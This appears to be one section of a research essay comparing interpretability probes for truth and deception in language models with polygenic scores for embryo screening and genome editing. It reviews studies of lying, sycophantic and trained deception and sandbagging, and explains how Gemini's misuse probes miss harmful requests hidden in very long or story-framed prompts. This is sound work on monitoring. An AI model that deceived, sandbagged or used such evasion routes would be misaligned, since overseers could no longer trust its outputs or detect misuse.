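Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) were much more pessimistic in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They used probes to predict whether a model's own answer to a question was correct, with seven question sets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. The probes transferred fairly well between some of the general-knowledge sets but lost a lot of accuracy in most other combinations.

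To compare two probes, the researchers used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular:

cosine = (w₁ · w₂) / (length of w₁ × length of w₂)

Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. When the researchers forced each probe to use only a few activation numbers, most pairs shared less than 15% of them. Pairs with a higher cosine similarity tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59. Azizian and colleagues concluded that language models probably have several "geometries of truth" and that these are "irreconcilable".

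That word seems too strong. Two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional activation space of the main model, Qwen 2.5 7B, would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so two probes with a cosine of 0.4 are far more similar than chance would produce. A single probe fitted to all seven tasks also performed only slightly worse than seven separate probes.

Other results support their pessimism better. A probe fitted to six of the tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe fitted to that task. The researchers also combined the directions for the six tasks to make one for the seventh. Even when they used labels from the seventh task to choose the combination, it did not match that task's own probe. One direction could work for all the tasks in the training data, but it did not generalize to a new task.

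### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that language models have general truth directions, narrow ones and others in between. They assembled true and false statements of five types:

- Definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides".
- Empirical, such as the boiling point of water.
- Logical, such as what follows if A implies B and B implies C.
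- Fictional, such as who carried the One Ring to Mordor.
- Ethical, such as "I told the jury the correct information", where the label is whether the behaviour is right.

They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model a science or mathematics question on its own, then asked it again with a biography of a user who has, say, a PhD in mathematics and believes a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie. They compared these lies with cases that had the same question and biography, but in which the user preferred a different answer and the model kept its original answer.

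In the "expectation-inverted" set, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true or false statement follows. Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies because the user expects false ones, which is an unusual definition of lying. A probe that responded only to literal truth would have an AUROC near 0 on this set, and one that responded only to whether the model did what the user expected would have an AUROC near 1.

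In Llama-3.3-70B, probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from the set used to fit them. Probes for any of the five types of truth also worked well on the other four, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying. A probe fitted to the expectation-inverted set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truth, which makes sense because that set's labels are reversed.

The researchers then fitted one probe to all the sets together, and it did about as well on each set as the best separate probe. At least one direction therefore separates honest from dishonest examples in every set, although probes fitted to a single set did not find it.

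Part of the gap between sycophantic lying and other falsehoods appears during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, probes fitted to four of the types of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in both the 70B and 8B Llama models. After it, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why assistants are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether it causes the behaviour.

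To find directions of different generality, they repeatedly fitted a probe to all the sets, recorded its direction and removed that direction from the activations. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the set. After removing the general directions and those that several sets shared, they could still find directions that worked on one set but were close to chance on the others.

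This shows that general and narrow directions coexist, but the narrow ones may not represent different kinds of truth. Another language model wrote most of the statements, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced misleading patterns. A quirk of wording in one set of statements would also produce a direction that works only on that set.

### Comparing directions where the activations vary

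Cosine similarity treats every direction in activation space as equally important, even though activations hardly vary along most of them. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each activation has 8,192 numbers, but Ying and colleagues estimate that nearly all the variation in their data lies in fewer than 100 dimensions. They therefore weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations in the target data:

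weighted cosine = (w₁ᵀ Σ w₂) / √((w₁ᵀ Σ w₁) × (w₂ᵀ Σ w₂))

Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the activations have a variance of 1 along the first direction and 0.01 along the second, with no correlation between them. The plain cosine is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, which makes the probes look like near opposites. The weighted cosine is (1 − 0.09) / (1 + 0.09) = 0.83. The probes' weights differ only along the second direction, where the activations barely vary, so the probes will rank most inputs in a similar order.

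The weighted cosine predicted the AUROC of one set's probe on another set with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine. This suggests that the low cosines Azizian and colleagues found make their probes look more different than they are in practice.

The 0.98 is less remarkable than it looks, because the weighted cosine is exactly the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the target data. The target's own probe is nearly perfect there, so its output nearly matches the labels, and any other probe that agrees with it must also be accurate. Calculating the weighted cosine also requires a probe fitted to the target, so researchers cannot use it to predict whether a probe will work on a kind of lie for which they have no labels.

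### Can failed transfer show that no general direction exists?

Ying and colleagues argue that a truth probe's failure on a new kind of text does not imply that the model lacks a general truth direction. A small example shows why they are right.

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers that vary independently around their averages. In every kind of text, the first number averages 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with a variance of 1 around each average. In the source text, the second number averages 3 for true statements and −3 for false ones, also with a variance of 1. In the target text, the second number is unrelated to truth and has a variance of 10. If the variation follows a bell curve, the best weight for each number is proportional to the difference between its true and false averages, divided by its variance.

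| Probe | Weights | AUROC on source | AUROC on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the source | 1 and 3 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Fitted to equal amounts of both | 1 and 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| First number only | 1 and 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A general direction exists by construction, and it alone would have an AUROC of 0.92 everywhere. The probe fitted to the source still fails on new kinds of text because the second number is a better predictor on the source. Giving that number less weight would lower accuracy on the source, so no amount of extra source data would fix the problem.

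Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, found a similar failure in a language model. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave the false answer in every rival trial tested. A probe for the true bit, fitted only to ally trials, had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations.

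In the ally trials, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the labels fit both equally well. In the rival trials they are opposites, so a probe for the required answer will rank the true bits almost exactly backwards. The first result could therefore occur even if the model had not learned to hide the truth.

The second probe had the advantage of about twice as many examples and of labels for rival trials. The prompt also contains the bit, so the probe may just be detecting a copy of it. The main point holds despite these limitations, because the experiment only needs to show that information about the truth was still there.

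In another experiment, Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B under the same instruction to deceive rivals. One was fitted to ally trials with that instruction and the other to ally trials with a different instruction. Both were 100% accurate on new ally trials with the instruction being tested. On the same rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986, so testing only the probe that scored 0.080 would have missed a direction that works.

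### What a joint probe shows

A probe can also be accurate on several subjects when the network has no general representation of truth. Suppose a network uses one activation for truth in geography and another for truth in arithmetic, and each is always zero for the other subject. A probe that adds the two activations will be accurate on both subjects. Azizian and colleagues found something similar when they added the weights of their seven probes. The sum did about as well as a probe fitted to all seven tasks. A jointly fitted probe shows that one direction can decode truth in all the training sets, but the network may not use that direction as a single feature.

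Ying and colleagues looked for evidence that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model uses these directions by shifting its activations along them while it answered 1,024 factual questions. They subtracted the log probability of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, from that of the correct answer. Shifting along the narrow directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5%. Shifting along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. They suggest that the general direction may be a blend of narrow ones, and that only the narrow ones affect the model's answers.

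The evidence for this is fairly weak. The effects are small, and the questions test factual knowledge, which is also the source of most of the narrow directions. The direction specific to sycophantic lying did even worse than the general one. Marks and Tegmark had also found that a direction taken only from number comparisons could change Llama-2-70B's true-or-false judgments about Spanish words. So a direction taken from one kind of statement can sometimes change a model's judgments about another kind, at least when the statements are simple.

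### Selecting the parts that transfer

If a probe fails because it gives weight to the wrong features, removing those features should help. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios in which the model is honest or deceptive, then evaluated them on other scenarios, including ones about concealing insider trading and about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

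They took the 100 principal components with the most variance in the source activations. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved AUROC on the target, and stopped when no addition helped noticeably. They used target labels to choose the components but took the weights only from the source data. On average, they kept 15 components for insider trading and 14 for sandbagging.

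| Probe | Insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to all source activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Source weights, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Source weights, components chosen without target data | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Fitted to target labels | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Yoo and Skapars measured accuracy on target examples that they had not used to choose the components, so the improvement is not just memorisation. But choosing the components still fits the probe to the target, so the second row is an upper limit on what source weights can achieve. A researcher looking for an unfamiliar kind of deception would not have the labels needed to choose components this way.

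The third row shows a fairer test. For each component, a language model read the source examples with the highest and lowest values, described how the two groups differed, and rated how likely that difference was to apply elsewhere. Keeping the 19 highest-rated components recovered 78% of the possible improvement for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. Keeping the components that the source probe weighted most heavily did not help, as we would expect from the example with two numbers.

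The study covered one model and one source, and it did not test whether the model uses the selected components. The procedure's success shows that the source data contained useful directions that the ordinary probe mostly missed. But the procedure chose a different set of components for each target, so its success does not show that one direction works for all deception.

### Is it only the wording?

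Probes can be accurate because they recognise where a text comes from. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, used nine collections of essays in seven languages to fit linear and non-linear probes that predict how well people write in a language they are learning. Their measure of agreement with human ratings is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large errors more than small ones.

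The probes' average score was 0.587 on new essays from the same collections, but 0.379 on a collection that the researchers had left out of the fitting. A simple model that used only an essay's length, average sentence length and average word length did almost as well on the left-out collections, where the probes' lead over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

Differences in the mix of ratings help explain this. About 96% of the Italian essays were at the second or third level of the scale, while 76% of one English collection was at the fourth level or above. A probe could therefore predict many ratings correctly from the language or essay topic alone. Some of the fall may also come from the labels, because one collection used panels of raters and another used the level of the student's course. Even so, a probe fitted to eight collections was not reliable on a ninth.

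Wording can also inflate the accuracy of truth probes. In *How High Is 0.6?*, a classifier saw only short sequences of letters and words from each statement, without any activations. It was 97–99% accurate on number comparisons, presumably because a statement that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true. We can therefore learn little about the network from a probe's accuracy within such a dataset.

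But Marks and Tegmark found transfer that wording does not explain. When the text classifier was trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, it was 49% accurate, against 97% for the best probes. When it was trained on statements about cities and their negations and tested on negated translations, it was 50% accurate, against 96–99% for the probes. This is good evidence that those probes detected something in the activations that the sets of statements share.

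Examples on different topics may share something other than truth or deception. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe fitted to lies about one topic, such as geography, had an AUROC of 1.0 on lies about the other topics tested. However, all the examples used the same prompt template, so the probe may only have recognised the template for lying. A convincing test would also vary how researchers get the model to lie.

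### Broader and better-balanced training data

Fitting a probe to several kinds of text usually helps it work on new kinds. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) first fitted probes to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On three other sets, these probes had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model. When the probes were fitted jointly to several sets and tested on one left out, the AUROC was 0.73 to 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models. In three older GPT-2 models, joint fitting raised the AUROC by at most 0.05.

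This seems to contradict Azizian and colleagues, whose probes did poorly on a seventh task after training on six. However, Cho and colleagues gave the models ready-made right and wrong answers, while Azizian and colleagues used the models' own answers and included mathematics problems. Neither study shows which difference matters, but probes may well transfer less easily to a new kind of task than to another set of factual questions.

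Researchers can also arrange the labels so that misleading features don't help the probe. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, added the word "True" or "False" to each of a model's answers and fitted probes to predict whether the added word was right. Half of the correct answers and half of the wrong answers got "True", and the rest got "False". Length, for example, no longer helps even if correct answers tend to be shorter, because short answers are equally common under both labels.

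Bhandari and colleagues fitted these probes to one set of trivia questions and tested them on two others, in three models. The AUROC was 0.68–0.74 on one set and 0.57–0.68 on the other, which asks about more obscure subjects. The probes beat conventional ones in five of the six comparisons, although the conventional probes had been more accurate on the original questions in two of the three models. Bhandari and colleagues say this rules out the idea that models lack a transferable signal of correctness. The result does count against that idea, but the signal is weak and these probes were not linear. The two kinds of probe also read activations at different points in the text, so their labels may not explain the whole difference in performance.

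Deception may be more varied than factual error. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to activations from Gemma-2-9B under many different pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, then tested them on ten sets of examples. Probes fitted with a standard pair of instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689, and those fitted with the best single pair averaged 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each set raised the average to 0.797. Probes fitted directly to a set were nearly perfect on nine of the ten. Natarajan and colleagues recommend choosing a probe for the kind of deception an organisation is worried about.

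That is sensible advice for someone who knows what kind of deception to expect. The result is weaker as evidence against a general direction, because the 0.797 partly reflects choosing the best probes after seeing the scores, and each probe came from a single pair of instructions. A probe fitted jointly to many kinds of deception might do better than any of these probes.

Detectors that work well on instructed lies may also be less accurate on other lies. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Detectors that had worked well on instructed lies, including two activation probes, were much less accurate on these models. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, found that larger and more varied training data improved detection on text unlike the training data, though their strongest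 probes are not linear. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data as diverse as possible, but warn that a broadly trained probe may still miss a new kind of deception.

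## Uses that need only prediction and uses that need causes

A predictor may be good enough for its purpose even if it doesn't show what causes the outcome. Plomin and von Stumm's defence of prediction without explanation holds when a hospital is deciding whom to screen first, but not when someone wants to prevent a disease by changing DNA. The table sorts the main uses by what they require.

| Use | What it requires | What it can do without |
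|---|---|---|
| Ranking people or flagging texts | Accuracy in the target | Any knowledge of causes |
| Choosing among siblings' embryos | Accuracy within families | Knowing which variants are causal |
| Breeding from high-scoring animals for generations | Accuracy that survives selection and recombination | Knowing which variants are causal, if breeders keep updating the weights |
| Editing genomes | The causal variants themselves | Knowing every step from variant to disease |
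| Changing a network's behaviour along a direction | A direction that the network's later layers use | High accuracy as a probe |

### Flagging dangerous requests to Gemini

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect people who ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. Running a probe takes little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway, and the probe can detect these requests whether or not the model uses the information that the probe reads. But it can miss more attacks when real requests differ from the examples used to fit it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that their simplest probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in very long ones.

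The simplest probe scores the activation of every token in Gemini 2.5 Flash and takes the average:

output = (w · h₁ + w · h₂ + … + w · hₙ) / n

Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens that score 4 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero. In a prompt of 300 tokens, the average is (400 − 200) / 300 = 0.67, so the probe flags it. If someone puts the same request in 900,000 tokens of harmless code, the average is almost the same as for the code alone, about −1, so the probe does not flag it.

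One remedy is to average over a few neighbouring tokens at a time and use the highest result, which is 4 in both prompts. But a longer prompt gives harmless text more chances to cause a false alarm. If each stretch of harmless text has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing one, a prompt with 300 stretches will almost never do so, while a prompt with 900,000 will do so 59% of the time.

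An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but it still averages over the whole prompt. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests instead computes this weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest value.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
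| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also fitted to long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Fitting the attention probe to long prompts worked well but took 22 times the resources of fitting it to short ones. The selected probe did nearly as well when fitted only to short prompts. In this case, the researchers could fix most of the failure without new data, because the per-token scores were still useful and the averaging had hidden them.

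Combining a probe with a language model helped further. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's output is very low, flags it if the output is very high, and otherwise has the language model classify it. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide.

Disguised attacks remain hard to detect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as parts of a story, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Some harmless questions resemble attacks, such as how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, and the selected probe wrongly flagged 7% of the short ones tested.

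### Choosing among embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos and must decide which to transfer to the womb first. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) lists four American companies that score embryos for them: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight. Nucleus says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, body mass index and intelligence (CBS News, *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, December 2026).

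Choosing an embryo doesn't require knowing which variants are causal. An embryo that inherits the stretch of chromosome containing a marker usually inherits the nearby causal variant too. But accuracy that comes from family background or ancestry doesn't help with this choice.

Klausner, Revital and colleagues (2026), in *PEStimate*, present a calculator for the benefits, based on a standard model in which everyone has an underlying liability to a disease and develops it if the liability exceeds a threshold. For an embryo,

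liability = parents' average score + embryo's deviation from that average + everything else

Parents can select only on the deviation. If the score explains a share r² of the variance in liability across the population, the deviation has a variance of r²/2, because the other half of the score's variance lies between families.

Take type 2 diabetes, for which Klausner and colleagues use a lifetime risk of 19.9% and an r² of 0.21. The deviation then has a standard deviation of √0.105 = 0.32. The lowest of five random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so choosing the lowest-scoring of five embryos lowers liability by 1.16 × 0.32 = 0.38. Applying the same method to other numbers of embryos gives these approximate risks, if every embryo would lead to a birth:

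| Embryos to choose from | Child's risk of type 2 diabetes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9% |
| 2 | 14.8% |
| 3 | 12.6% |
| 5 | 10.4% |

Many transferred embryos do not lead to a birth, and earlier estimates ignored this. If each of the five embryos has an even chance of leading to a birth, and at least one does, the expected risk is about 14%, not 10.4%. Klausner and colleagues prove that using the average number of births in the calculation would still overstate the benefit, because each extra embryo lowers the risk by less than the one before it. Here the second lowers it by 5.1 percentage points and the third by only 2.2.

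The calculator gives very different results for different couples:

- If one parent has schizophrenia and the couple has an average of four embryos, choosing the lowest-scoring one reduces the child's risk from 7.95% to 6.43%. About 66 such couples would have to use screening to prevent one case.
- If a couple has a child with type 1 diabetes, high scores themselves and five embryos, the next child's risk falls from 4.45% to 2.24%.
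- If a couple has enough embryos for two births and merely avoids those in the top tenth for heart disease risk, the child's risk falls from 8.3% to 7.91%.

The benefit in the last case is small mainly because most embryos are not in the top tenth, so the rule rarely changes the choice. Always choosing the lower-scoring of the two embryos would reduce the risk to about 6.9%, calculated by the method used for diabetes.

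Most of these figures depend on how well the scores work within families. Moore, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks*, tested 17 disease scores that Herasight developed and found no loss of accuracy within families for 16 of them. They estimate that when both parents have type 2 diabetes, choosing among ten embryos would lower the child's risk by 12–20 percentage points. This is plausible, since scores for physical traits such as body mass index also lose little accuracy within families, but Herasight sells the service, so an independent test would be more convincing.

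*A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a small independent test of breast cancer scores on 184 Chinese women, some with breast cancer and the others their unaffected sisters. The best score had an AUROC of 0.60 (confidence interval 0.52 to 0.68). The researchers then applied it to 1,722 real embryos from couples who were having tests for single-gene diseases. Choosing by score instead of by appearance under a microscope, the usual method, lowered the chosen embryo's score by an average of only 12 percentiles, or 10 after excluding embryos with the wrong number of chromosomes. Nobody knows whether such a small shift would noticeably reduce cancer.

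The expected gains for intelligence are also modest. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports a score that explains 16.4% of the variance in a reasoning test among unrelated people. If the score worked as well within families, choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos that would all lead to births would raise the expected test result by a third of a standard deviation, or 5 IQ points. If the score's slope shrank within families as much as the slope of the cognitive score tested by Okbay and colleagues, the gain would be about 4 points.

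Parents must also decide how to weigh one disease against another. Genomic Prediction and Herasight combine the risks into an index. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports Herasight's estimate that most people gain one to four years of healthy life. When the blogger tried the index on twenty embryos, the best one gained 1.66 years.

Professional bodies oppose selling these tests. In *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), the American Society for Reproductive Medicine says that clinics should not offer them and that they belong in supervised research. The society also says that selecting for traits such as height and intelligence falls outside reproductive medicine. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics concluded that "the practice has moved too fast with too little evidence". Porneso reports that the International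 Society of Psychiatric Genetics does not recommend polygenic scores for clinical use.

ASRM warns that relative risks can mislead parents. Screening might reduce the risk of type 1 diabetes by 35%, but the disease affects only 0.34% of Americans, so the absolute reduction is 0.12 percentage points. More than 800 couples would need screening to prevent one case. This objection is much weaker for type 2 diabetes, which is common, and for couples with a strong family history.

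The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology objects that predictions for individuals are highly unreliable because the margins of error are so wide. That is a good reason not to promise any couple a healthy child, but choosing embryos by score could still lower the average risk across many couples, which requires only that lower-scoring siblings fall ill less often. The harder problem is that the weights come from adults who grew up decades ago, and it will take decades more to find out how well those weights predict disease in today's embryos.

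### Breeding for many generations

Animal and plant breeders have used scores in a similar way for much longer. In genomic selection, they estimate marker weights from animals with known traits, such as milk yield, then score young animals from their DNA and breed from the best. They don't need to know the causal variants, but accuracy falls with each generation unless they update the weights.

One cause is recombination, the shuffling of chromosomes between generations. Let c be the chance that shuffling separates a marker from a causal variant in one generation. With probability 1 − c they stay together, and with probability c the offspring gets a new pairing, which is random if animals mate at random. If allele frequencies stay the same, the correlation after t generations is therefore

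r(t) = r(0) × (1 − c)ᵗ

For a marker close to the causal variant, the recombination rate c between them might be 0.01. After ten generations, their correlation r is 90% of its original value. The variance explained by the marker depends on r², so it falls to 82% of its original value. For a more distant marker with c = 0.1, the correlation falls to 35% and the variance explained falls to 12%.

Markers can also predict an animal's traits by showing which family it belongs to. David Habier and colleagues showed by simulation in 2007 that this gives scores some accuracy even without LD between markers and causal variants. This part of the accuracy disappears quickly as new generations become more distantly related to the animals used to estimate the weights, while the part due to LD lasts longer. A test on the next generation alone can therefore overstate how long a score will stay accurate.

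Selection also changes the correlations. Breeding from high-scoring animals makes the alleles with positive weights more common, and a marker that nearly every animal carries does little to distinguish them. If the frequency of a causal allele rises from 50% to 90%, the variance it contributes falls from 0.5b² to 0.18b², where b is the effect of one copy. Selection also makes favourable alleles on different chromosomes negatively correlated, because among animals chosen for a high total, those with few favourable alleles on one chromosome tend to have many on others.

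Breeders who select on scores tend to pick animals whose scores overestimate their merit, along with animals that are truly superior. Optimising against any predictor can break the correlation it relies on. Breeders can reduce this problem by measuring traits in recent generations and re-estimating the weights, which is harder in humans because each generation takes decades.

### Editing the genome

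Editing a marker that is only near a causal variant changes the polygenic score but does not affect the disease. For height, Boyle and colleagues estimated that there is only about one causal SNP for every sixteen associated ones.

In *Heritable polygenic editing* (*Nature*, 2025), Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues assumed that the variants most strongly linked to several diseases were causal, and calculated the effect of replacing the risk alleles with protective ones in an average embryo. They predicted that ten edits would reduce the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2%, of schizophrenia from 1% to 0.1%, and of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to under 0.6%. The risk of major depression would fall only from 15% to 9%. They also predicted that five edits would reduce LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations.

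These effects are far larger than embryo selection could achieve. Visscher and colleagues cite calculations that shifting a trait by one standard deviation through selection would take a couple tens of thousands of embryos. Selection is limited to alleles the parents carry, whereas editing can introduce protective alleles that neither parent has.

Removing both copies of a risk allele changes the average person's liability by

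2 × frequency of the risk allele × effect of one copy

A variant can be very useful for editing even if it is almost useless for prediction. For example, ten variants could each have a risk allele with a frequency of 98% that raises liability by 0.08 standard deviations per copy. Editing all ten would lower the average person's liability by 10 × 2 × 0.98 × 0.08 = 1.57 standard deviations, enough to reduce a risk of 10% to 0.2%. But a score made from these variants would explain only 0.25% of the variance in liability, because nearly everyone carries the same alleles.

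The benefit of editing in this example also depends heavily on the variants being causal. If only one of the ten affects the disease, the risk falls from 10% to about 7.5%. Visscher and colleagues tested a milder mistake for heart disease, in which the two most important variants had no effect. Editing then cut the risk by a factor of 9.5, compared with 32.2 when all ten variants were causal. Starting from a risk of 6%, the final risk would be about 0.6% instead of 0.2%.

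Visscher and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications. Nobody can yet make this many precise edits in an embryo, and edits in the wrong place could be harmful. Variants that protect against one disease may increase the risk of another. Effects may also change with the environment, which would considerably reduce the predicted benefits. They still think that editing tens or hundreds of causal variants could become technically possible within about 30 years.

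A reply in the same issue of *Nature*, *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), argues that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain. Both sides agree that editing is not feasible today. The model's main weakness is that its most impressive results assume the hardest step is already done, namely finding the causal variants and learning what else they do. The model is best read as an estimate of how much could be gained from that knowledge.

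*Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos*, from the campaign group Center for Genetics and Society, quotes a post in which Nucleus called itself a "natural pathway" for bringing embryo editing into clinical care. A company that sells polygenic scores would need a different kind of evidence to sell embryo editing.

### Detecting deception and steering it

Steering a network means changing its behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. The experiments on truth directions had mixed results. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares detection and steering more directly. Luikham gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a fact, a scenario and a question from a user. In the "instructed" prompts, the model was told to be honest, to make something up (fabrication) or to leave something out (omission). In the "spontaneous" prompts, the scenario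 only gave the model a reason to deceive, and another language model judged whether it had.

Probes fitted to the model's spontaneous answers had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones. Probes fitted to instructed answers reached at most 0.918 on spontaneous ones. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also works on the obvious cases. The probes fitted to instructed answers were much worse at telling the kinds of deception apart, and correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

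To steer the model, Luikham added the difference-of-means direction between deceptive and honest examples to the activations at 14 layers while the model wrote its answer. The judge rated the deception in each answer from 0 to 100.

| Prompts | Kind of deception | No steering | Instructed direction added | Spontaneous direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
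| Spontaneous | Omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Instructed to be honest | Fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Instructed to be honest | Omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

The instructed direction was much better at causing fabrication, even in spontaneous prompts, although spontaneous examples had produced the better probes. For omission, the two directions were about equally effective. Subtracting either direction made the model more honest. Among spontaneous prompts that had led to fabrication, 97% of the answers became honest after subtracting the instructed direction and 86% after subtracting the spontaneous one, compared with 35% for random directions. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were few such prompts.

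Probes generally worked best on activations from the tokens of the answer, while the best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The table's directions for spontaneous deception come from that last prompt token, even though a probe for spontaneous deception had an AUROC of only 0.604 there.

The way Luikham built the directions may help explain this. We would expect an AUROC of 0.60 if the averages for honest and deceptive examples were only about 0.36 standard deviations apart, with the two groups mostly overlapping. But Luikham scaled each direction to a standard length before adding it, which discards the size of the original difference. A change much larger than the natural variation can alter the answer even if the natural variation hardly predicts it.

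The steering results therefore show that the later layers respond to these directions, at least in this one model, but not that the directions normally determine whether the model deceives anyone. A developer who only wants more honest answers may not need to know whether they do, provided that steering has no harmful side effects. Luikham found that stronger steering made the model's writing less coherent.

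## How far the comparison between scores and probes holds

In both fields, some tasks need only prediction and others require knowing causes, so one argument might cover both scores and probes. No published source appears to make the full comparison, though Plomin and von Stumm's appeal to machine learning points toward it. The closest known work is Arcadia's *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network*. The company trained a network to predict traits from simulated genotypes, then used an interpretability method to recover the genetic effects the network had learned. It did not examine whether probes and scores mislead in the same way.

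### The argument

1. A polygenic score and a linear probe are both weighted sums, and researchers choose the weights to predict a label in source data.
2. Fitting rewards any measurement that helps to predict the label, whatever the reason for the correlation.
3. Some measurements help only because they correlate with something else that matters, such as a causal variant or the activity that a network's later layers use.
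4. Those correlations can differ between source and target.
5. Accuracy in the source therefore doesn't show that the predictor has found causes, or that it will stay accurate in the target.

The conclusion is modest. An accurate predictor may still have found causes, and it may still transfer.

Fitting does not always give weight to a proxy. If the data include the cause itself, its effect is linear and the sample is unlimited, a single least-squares regression on all the measurements will give the proxy no weight, because it adds nothing to the prediction once the cause is included. Proxies receive weight when the cause is missing from the data, when researchers weight each measurement separately, or when the sample is too small to tell proxy and cause apart. All three conditions are common in a GWAS.

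Even with unlimited data, the probe that best predicts its label can weight the activations in a way that doesn't explain the model's answer. The label is usually a fact about the text, such as whether a statement is true, and the later layers may use something else to produce the answer. This problem remains even though a probe reads every activation at its layer and token, including any that the later layers use, which seems to give it an advantage over a polygenic score.

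### One formula for both

We can calculate how much accuracy a predictor keeps in a new population or a new kind of text with the same formula for scores and probes. Let x be the list of measurements (allele counts or activation numbers) and y the label, all measured from their averages in the target. Let w be the weights from the source and β the weights of the best linear predictor in the target. Then

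y = β · x + e

where the error e is uncorrelated with every measurement. If it were correlated with one, changing that measurement's weight would improve the prediction, and β would not be the best. The source predictor's covariance with the label is therefore the same as its covariance with the best prediction. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the measurements in the target, then

covariance of w · x with y = wᵀΣβ

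R² of the source weights = (wᵀΣβ)² / (wᵀΣw × variance of y)

best possible R² = βᵀΣβ / variance of y

Dividing the first R² by the second gives

R² of the source weights = best possible R² × (weighted cosine of w and β)²

This is the weighted cosine that Ying and colleagues used to compare truth probes.

In this example, a cause and a proxy each have a variance of 1, and the label depends only on the cause. The table shows the fraction of the best possible R² that each of two predictors achieves at different correlations between the proxy and the cause.

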